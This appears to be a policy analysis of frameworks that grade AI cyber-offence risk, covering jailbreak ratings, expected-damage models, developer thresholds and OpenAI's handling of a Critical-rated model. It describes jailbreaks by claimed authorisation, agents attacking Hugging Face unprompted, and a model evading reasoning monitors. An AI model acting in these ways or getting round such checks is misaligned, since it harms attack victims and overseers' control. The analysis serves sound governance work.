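Some measures treat human effort as one factor among several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, for example by presenting an attack as authorised research. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum set a 21 December deadline for comments on the draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes how the scores work and reports that the Forum advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

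| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Close to what the model can do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

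A jailbreak's severity combines its capability gain and scope, and its likelihood combines the two kinds of ease. The overall rating runs from low to critical.

Ease of deployment covers both autonomy and the skill the user needs. This handles the novice problem better than counting interventions does. The attacker in the OALABS case mostly got past Claude's refusals by claiming to do authorised testing. That trick is widely known and needs no hacking expertise, so it would score at or near 3 on both kinds of ease, however many prompts he typed. The drawback is that a single score combines autonomy and skill, so an automated attack that only an expert can launch and a manual one that a novice can follow might both end up in the middle.

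Adding the scores would also undervalue a single devastating exploit. Suppose a secret technique lets an expert get a model to find one new critical flaw. It scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for everything else, for a total of 3. A public trick that helps novices automate slightly improved versions of familiar attacks scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three factors, for a total of 10. The Forum reduces this problem by treating capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so ease of use can't make up for a weak capability.

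Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026. Assessors add four scores to get a minimum level, which they may then raise. They may do so if a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The draft also separates hacking expertise from skill at prompting models. If a jailbreak produces many results but only an expert can tell which ones work, the jailbreak's score for capability gain falls, because the attacker still has to judge the results.

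Both frameworks measure what attackers gain over the tools they already have. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. A jailbreak that finds it today rates zero, because every scanner detects it. This approach is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the ratings unsuitable as a fixed measure of danger. A rating can fall because a rival has released a more dangerous model, even though attackers are no worse off than before.

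The Forum's framework also rates ways around safeguards rather than the models themselves. A model released without safeguards has none to get around, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need a user to trick them.

### Expected damage

SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, tries to estimate harm directly. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In the simplest form, multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

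This changes the role of autonomy, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose 50 gangs each attack retailers four times a year, succeed in 5 per cent of attacks and cause $2 million of damage each time they succeed.

| Change | Gangs | Attempts each | Success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4 | 5% | $20 million |
| An agent runs attacks unattended | 50 | 20 | 5% | $100 million |
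| An AI writes better exploits for people to use | 50 | 4 | 25% | $100 million |
| Novices can now run attacks | 250 | 4 | 5% | $100 million |
| Unattended agent with better exploits | 50 | 20 | 25% | $500 million |

The unattended agent would rank high on an autonomy scale and the exploit writer low, though they do the same damage. Together they multiply the original damage by 25, and neither a skill grade nor an autonomy grade alone would show this. In practice the factors interact, since novices would probably fail more often and retailers would improve their defences as attacks increased.

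Murray and colleagues break each attack into ATT&CK tactics and estimate how AI with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, changes each risk factor. For the best AI systems at the time, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine risk models. No single factor dominated across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. If these estimates are right, a scale based on how many people an attack needs will capture only some of the ways AI increases harm.

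The method also lets a developer estimate the effect of a safeguard. If identity checks halve the number of gangs that can use a model, the expected damage halves. An autonomy level can't be used for this estimate, because it stays the same whoever has access to the model.

The estimates are much less certain than the formula. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine scenarios, with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the researchers had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. Where both gave estimates, the models' estimates of total risk were lower than the experts'. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success. The method is therefore least certain about the quantities that an unattended agent would change most.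 Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Multiplying by the number of hostile actors also leaves out attacks like the Hugging Face break-in, which had none, because the calculated risk is zero. To include such attacks, SaferAI would need another scenario that uses the number of agents at work instead of the number of attackers, and an estimate of how often an agent starts an attack nobody asked for.

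## Attaching rules to levels

A level affects a model only once a company or government attaches a duty to it, such as testing the model, limiting who can use it or pausing its training. Six large AI developers have written cyber thresholds that carry such duties. California and the European Union have each described the cyber risks they expect developers to manage.

### Where current rules draw the line

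OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale, either by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

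In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both from 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the thresholds of the Forum's members, including Google DeepMind, as of January 2026.

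In this table, "autonomy" means that the absence of people is one of the conditions.

| Clause | What it covers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, operations route | Complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Operation |
| OpenAI High, vulnerabilities route | Finding and exploiting useful flaws | Skill |
| OpenAI Critical, zero-day route | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, without human intervention | Skill and autonomy |
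| OpenAI Critical, strategy route | New kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, from a goal alone | Operation and autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None of the three |
| California, SB 53 | A cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Operation and autonomy |
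| EU code, cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating vulnerability discovery | Mostly skill |

Where these clauses mention autonomy, they treat it as something a system either has or lacks. None specifies what share of the work the system must do itself or how many interventions are allowed. A system that finds zero-days would therefore fall short of the Critical level whether it needed one hint per exploit or fifty.

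Google DeepMind's threshold, much like SaferAI's risk models, depends on how much harm a model adds, so it can cover both skills and whole operations. The company's first safety framework, in May 2024, had a separate cyber autonomy level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The Forum's table shows only the uplift level, although it leaves out thresholds on which members don't broadly agree.

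SB 53 has no capability level like High for a model to reach. The clause is part of the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which also requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but they choose the thresholds themselves and may set several tiers. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to defining measurable tiers for cyber offence, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, unless they can justify a different test.

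The Forum finds that its members' thresholds mostly concern models that give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, or that carry out complete attacks without human intervention. Amazon's threshold covers helping a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta has one threshold for an automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network and another for zero-days. As of January, Anthropic's threshold covered zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and network intrusions in a single clause.

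### The search for a driving-style scale

As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have adopted a scale for cyber operations like the one used for driving automation. Microsoft's scale is the closest in form, with four levels from Low to Critical. The levels depend on how much a model helps attackers and how skilled those attackers already are. At Medium, for example, a model partly automates separate tasks for a low-skilled attacker, such as identifying targets. At High, it gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks.

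The nearest model for duties that grow with autonomy comes from outside cyber offence. Reavis proposed six levels for the AI agents that businesses run, modelled on SAE's. A person approves each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3 the agent decides within set boundaries, and at Level 4 people only watch for anomalies. A Level 5 agent sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for businesses today. A business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent and review it once a year, while a Level 4 agent would need an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review. Reavis offered the proposal as a draft for discussion, and it covers what a company lets its own agents do.

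In April 2025, OpenAI dropped Low and Medium from its four capability levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution" of its safety work. It also moved autonomy from the list of capabilities with thresholds to a research category with no levels, called "Long-range Autonomy". This is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction. A model with High capabilities in any tracked area still needs a report on safeguards against *misalignment*, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. In that report, the developer can argue, for example, that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously.

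### What the step to Critical changed for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

The published evidence is about exploits. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when a browser opened a file, and another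 that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system administrator rights. None of this was a complete campaign, so Astra seems to have reached the top level through its skill at building exploits.

OpenAI also explained Critical in looser words than its framework uses. It described a model that can find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", while the framework requires the model to do so "without human intervention". A model that worked for a week with a person stepping in twice would fit the first description but not the second.

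The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress.

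The actual halt was partial. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements and continued smaller-scale training that met them. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, until 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. That confirmation formally began the duty to halt, but the duty was in effect already over because the new requirements were in place.

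OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the September announcement show how the treatment of the two models differed.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, High | GPT-6 Astra, Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards the framework requires | Before release, with security controls during development | During development as well as before release |
| Monitoring inside OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools | All use of the model with tools |
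| Refusals in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions, at first to a small group of testers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company also encrypts saved copies of the model and requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. A monitor checks customers' tool-using tasks and can stop suspicious actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

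Some of these changes would have happened without the new level. The Hugging Face break-in came only weeks before the first warning about Astra, and OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in reinforcement learning both to Astra and to the need for safer research environments after the break-in. The changes specific to Astra, such as monitoring all its tool use, are better evidence of the level's effect.

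The safeguards also have a weakness that the label doesn't reflect. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, but Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol does and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Moving to Critical made OpenAI rely more on monitoring, even though monitoring had become less dependable.

Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so the scale can't distinguish between models that reach it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that a more specialised model, released to vetted customers in November, helped build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, including 588 previously unknown ones. That model has the same rating as Astra. A company that has signed the EU code would need either a tier above Critical or a reason for using another test.

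### A yes-or-no rule again

One objection to grading is that it changes the form of the dispute without settling it. Suppose a lawmaker adopts a five-level scale and attaches a set of duties to it, with the full set counting as 100 points.

| Level | What the system does without human direction | Stepped duties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, it only advises | None | 0 |
| 2 | One phase | Testing and a public report | 25 |
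| 3 | Several phases, with at least one human decision in the campaign | Add monitoring and identity checks | 50 |
| 4 | A whole campaign against weak targets | Add sale to vetted customers only | 75 |
| 5 | A whole campaign against hardened targets | Add outside approval before release | 100 |

If the lawmaker imposes all the duties at Level 4 and none below it, all that matters is whether a system is at Level 4 or above, which is a binary hazard unit. Someone who thinks exploit writing is the real danger will want the trigger at Level 2, and someone who fears only complete attacks will want it at Level 4 or 5. This is the same disagreement about which capability should trigger the duties, now expressed as a choice of level.

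The choice of trigger can also affect protection against risks other than hacking by outsiders. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, expresses particular concern about OpenAI's cyber threshold, partly because cyber is the only category whose threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI requires those safeguards once it uses a High cyber model widely inside the company. Setting the threshold too high would therefore delay protection against the company's own agents as well as against criminals.

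The dispute could also recur over the list of phases. A system that only develops an exploit and uses it to get in performs two phases on MITRE's list, which makes it Level 3. If the lawmaker's list treats both steps as part of initial access, the same system performs one phase and is Level 2, so its owner would have a good reason to lobby for the shorter list.

The definition of human direction matters just as much. In the hypothetical theft from the retailer, the AI's share ranged from 80 to 94 per cent, depending on which human decisions counted. A rule triggered at 90 per cent would apply to the same theft under some ways of counting but not others.

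A developer can exploit all this with a single approval step. Suppose a company sells a Level 5 agent, which can break into well-protected networks by itself. If the company adds a button that a person must click before the break-in, the agent falls to Level 3. Under a single trigger at Level 4, that removes all 100 points of duties. A customer could then write a few lines of code that press the button every time. An attacker may keep the click too, but would gain little from the lower level. The developer is more likely to benefit, because an incident in which a person approved a step might fall outside a clause like California's.

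This trick works on scales that grade what a product permits. It should fail against OpenAI's thresholds, because OpenAI grades what a model can do. It tests models with the best available harness and almost no safety refusals, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of their ability. A tester who did the same would remove the approval button. Reavis wants software to enforce the limits on an agent, because a written policy can't stop one that has the access to act. By that standard, an approval step should lower a grade only if the developer enforces it on its own servers and the customer can't automate it.

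Grading a product with its safeguards on would also be circular. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. That review is human direction, so the protected Astra is less autonomous than the version OpenAI tested. If the law graded the protected version, Astra's level would fall, the duty to have the monitor could lapse, and removing the monitor would raise the level again.

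### Smaller errors, shared terms and early warning

Defenders of graded rules can accept that every trigger is a yes-or-no test and still prefer several small triggers to one large one. Wrongly grading a Level 4 system as Level 3 removes 100 points of safeguards if there is a single trigger at Level 4, but 25 if the duties are stepped.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because mistakes matter at more boundaries under stepped duties. The scale has four boundaries between levels. Grading a system one level too low loses 100 points at only one of them under the single trigger, and 25 points at each of the four under stepped duties. If mistakes are equally common at every boundary, the average loss per mistake is 25 points under both rules.

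Stepped duties work better than a single trigger if large gaps in safeguards do disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of the missing points, the average harm is 2,500 under the single trigger and 625 under stepped duties. Stepped duties also work better if mistakes cluster at the trigger, which is likely because a developer gains most there by arguing for a lower grade. However, if the approval button costs the company the equivalent of 60 points in lost customers, adding it is worthwhile under the single trigger, where it avoids all 100 points, but not under stepped duties, where moving from Level 5 to Level 3 saves only 50.

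Small duties also make it easier to start at a low level. Every agent that performs one phase alone is Level 2, including a defender's tool that maps its own company's network. Imposing the full set of duties on such a tool would be hard to justify, but 25 points for testing and a report might be acceptable.

Levels could also help developers report in common terms, but the existing scales show that developers would need shared definitions as well as shared names. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. OpenAI's cyber levels have no clause about beginners, so the same model might not even reach High on OpenAI's scale. The Forum acknowledges that its members have no settled meaning for "significant" help and little agreement on what counts as a well-secured target. Cyber still has no standards body like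 SAE to settle such terms.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company called in November for industry-wide thresholds, under which developers would show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause in training. The proposal covers AI in general and suggests measuring *perplexity*, or how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would be easy to compare between companies but would reveal little about a model's hacking ability.

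Comparable levels across companies could also weaken safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its protections if a rival releases a High or Critical model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. At present, OpenAI has to rate the rival's model on its own scale, which leaves room for doubt. A shared scale would make the comparison easier, so OpenAI could claim the exemption more easily.

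The early-warning argument has the best evidence. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. The company first treated a model as High in February 2026. It says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after that, so when Astra came close to Critical in August, it had months of work on refusals and detection to build on. A rule triggered only at Critical would have imposed nothing until then.

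Even so, the warning in December came from test scores. GPT-5 had solved 27 per cent of a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 per cent in November. That rise was visible without named levels. OpenAI's framework also requires the company to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, but a binary rule could include the same requirement. The High level added a duty that applied immediately, which is harder to postpone than a plan.

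Levels must also be far enough apart in time to give warning. OpenAI took about seven months to go from High to Critical, but only 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to confirming it. On AISI's ranges, models have gone within one generation from never finishing an attack to always finishing, so a model could pass through a middle level before anyone had met the duties attached to it.

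### Three invented systems

Three systems show how much the choice of rule affects the result. The *exploit finder* discovers unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writes working exploits for them without help, then stops. The *weak-target runner* carries out an entire theft from a retailer without human direction, but it fails whenever the victim patches promptly or watches its network. The *one-approval runner* can steal from well-protected companies by using stolen passwords and configuration mistakes, but it pauses once, before breaking in, for a person to approve the plan.

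| Rule | Exploit finder | Weak-target runner | One-approval runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI Critical | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Probably | Depends on total harm | Probably |
| SB 53's cyber clause | No | Only if one incident could do enough damage | No, if the approval is meaningful |
| EU code, cyber offence | Probably | Arguable | Probably |
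| HACCA definition | No | No | No, or arguable under the "direction" wording |
| Invented scale, single trigger at Level 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Invented scale, stepped duties | Level 2, 25 points | Level 4, 75 points | Level 3, 50 points |

The "arguable" verdicts depend on how particular words are read. The weak-target runner doesn't attack "reasonably hardened" targets, but it automatically finds and exploits unpatched servers, whose flaws OpenAI could call "operationally relevant". The one-approval runner gets a goal and one click, which is slightly more than "only" a goal, and its methods may not count as novel.

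SB 53's test of meaningful oversight handles approvals given without review better than a count of human directions does. A gang member who approves 50 plans an hour without reading them gives 50 human directions, but a court could reasonably decide that none was meaningful oversight. The drawback is that a developer can't know beforehand how much attention makes an approval meaningful.

A more serious problem with the invented scale is that it puts the weak-target runner highest, although a state spy agency would almost certainly prefer either of the others. The weak-target runner could still do great damage, because many schools and clinics have poor security, but the scale doesn't measure that. The scale also forces scope and human direction into a single ranking.

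Stepped duties only partly fix this. Suppose the exploit finder and the one-approval runner should both get the full 100 points. The single trigger gives them none, a shortfall of 200 points. Stepped duties give them 75 in total, which cuts the shortfall to 125. They don't remove more of it because both systems are two or three levels out of place, and smaller steps help most when a system is only one level out.

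If the one-approval runner were tested without its button and the attack still worked, it would rise to Level 5 and the missing points would fall to 75. Those all belong to the exploit finder, which already works without human direction, so counting that direction better can't recover them. A lawmaker could give zero-day discovery its own route to Level 5, as OpenAI does by joining its routes with "or". The finder would then get the full set of duties, but "Level 5" would no longer show whether a developer should worry about a customer taking away exploits or an agent continuing alone after the customer logs off.
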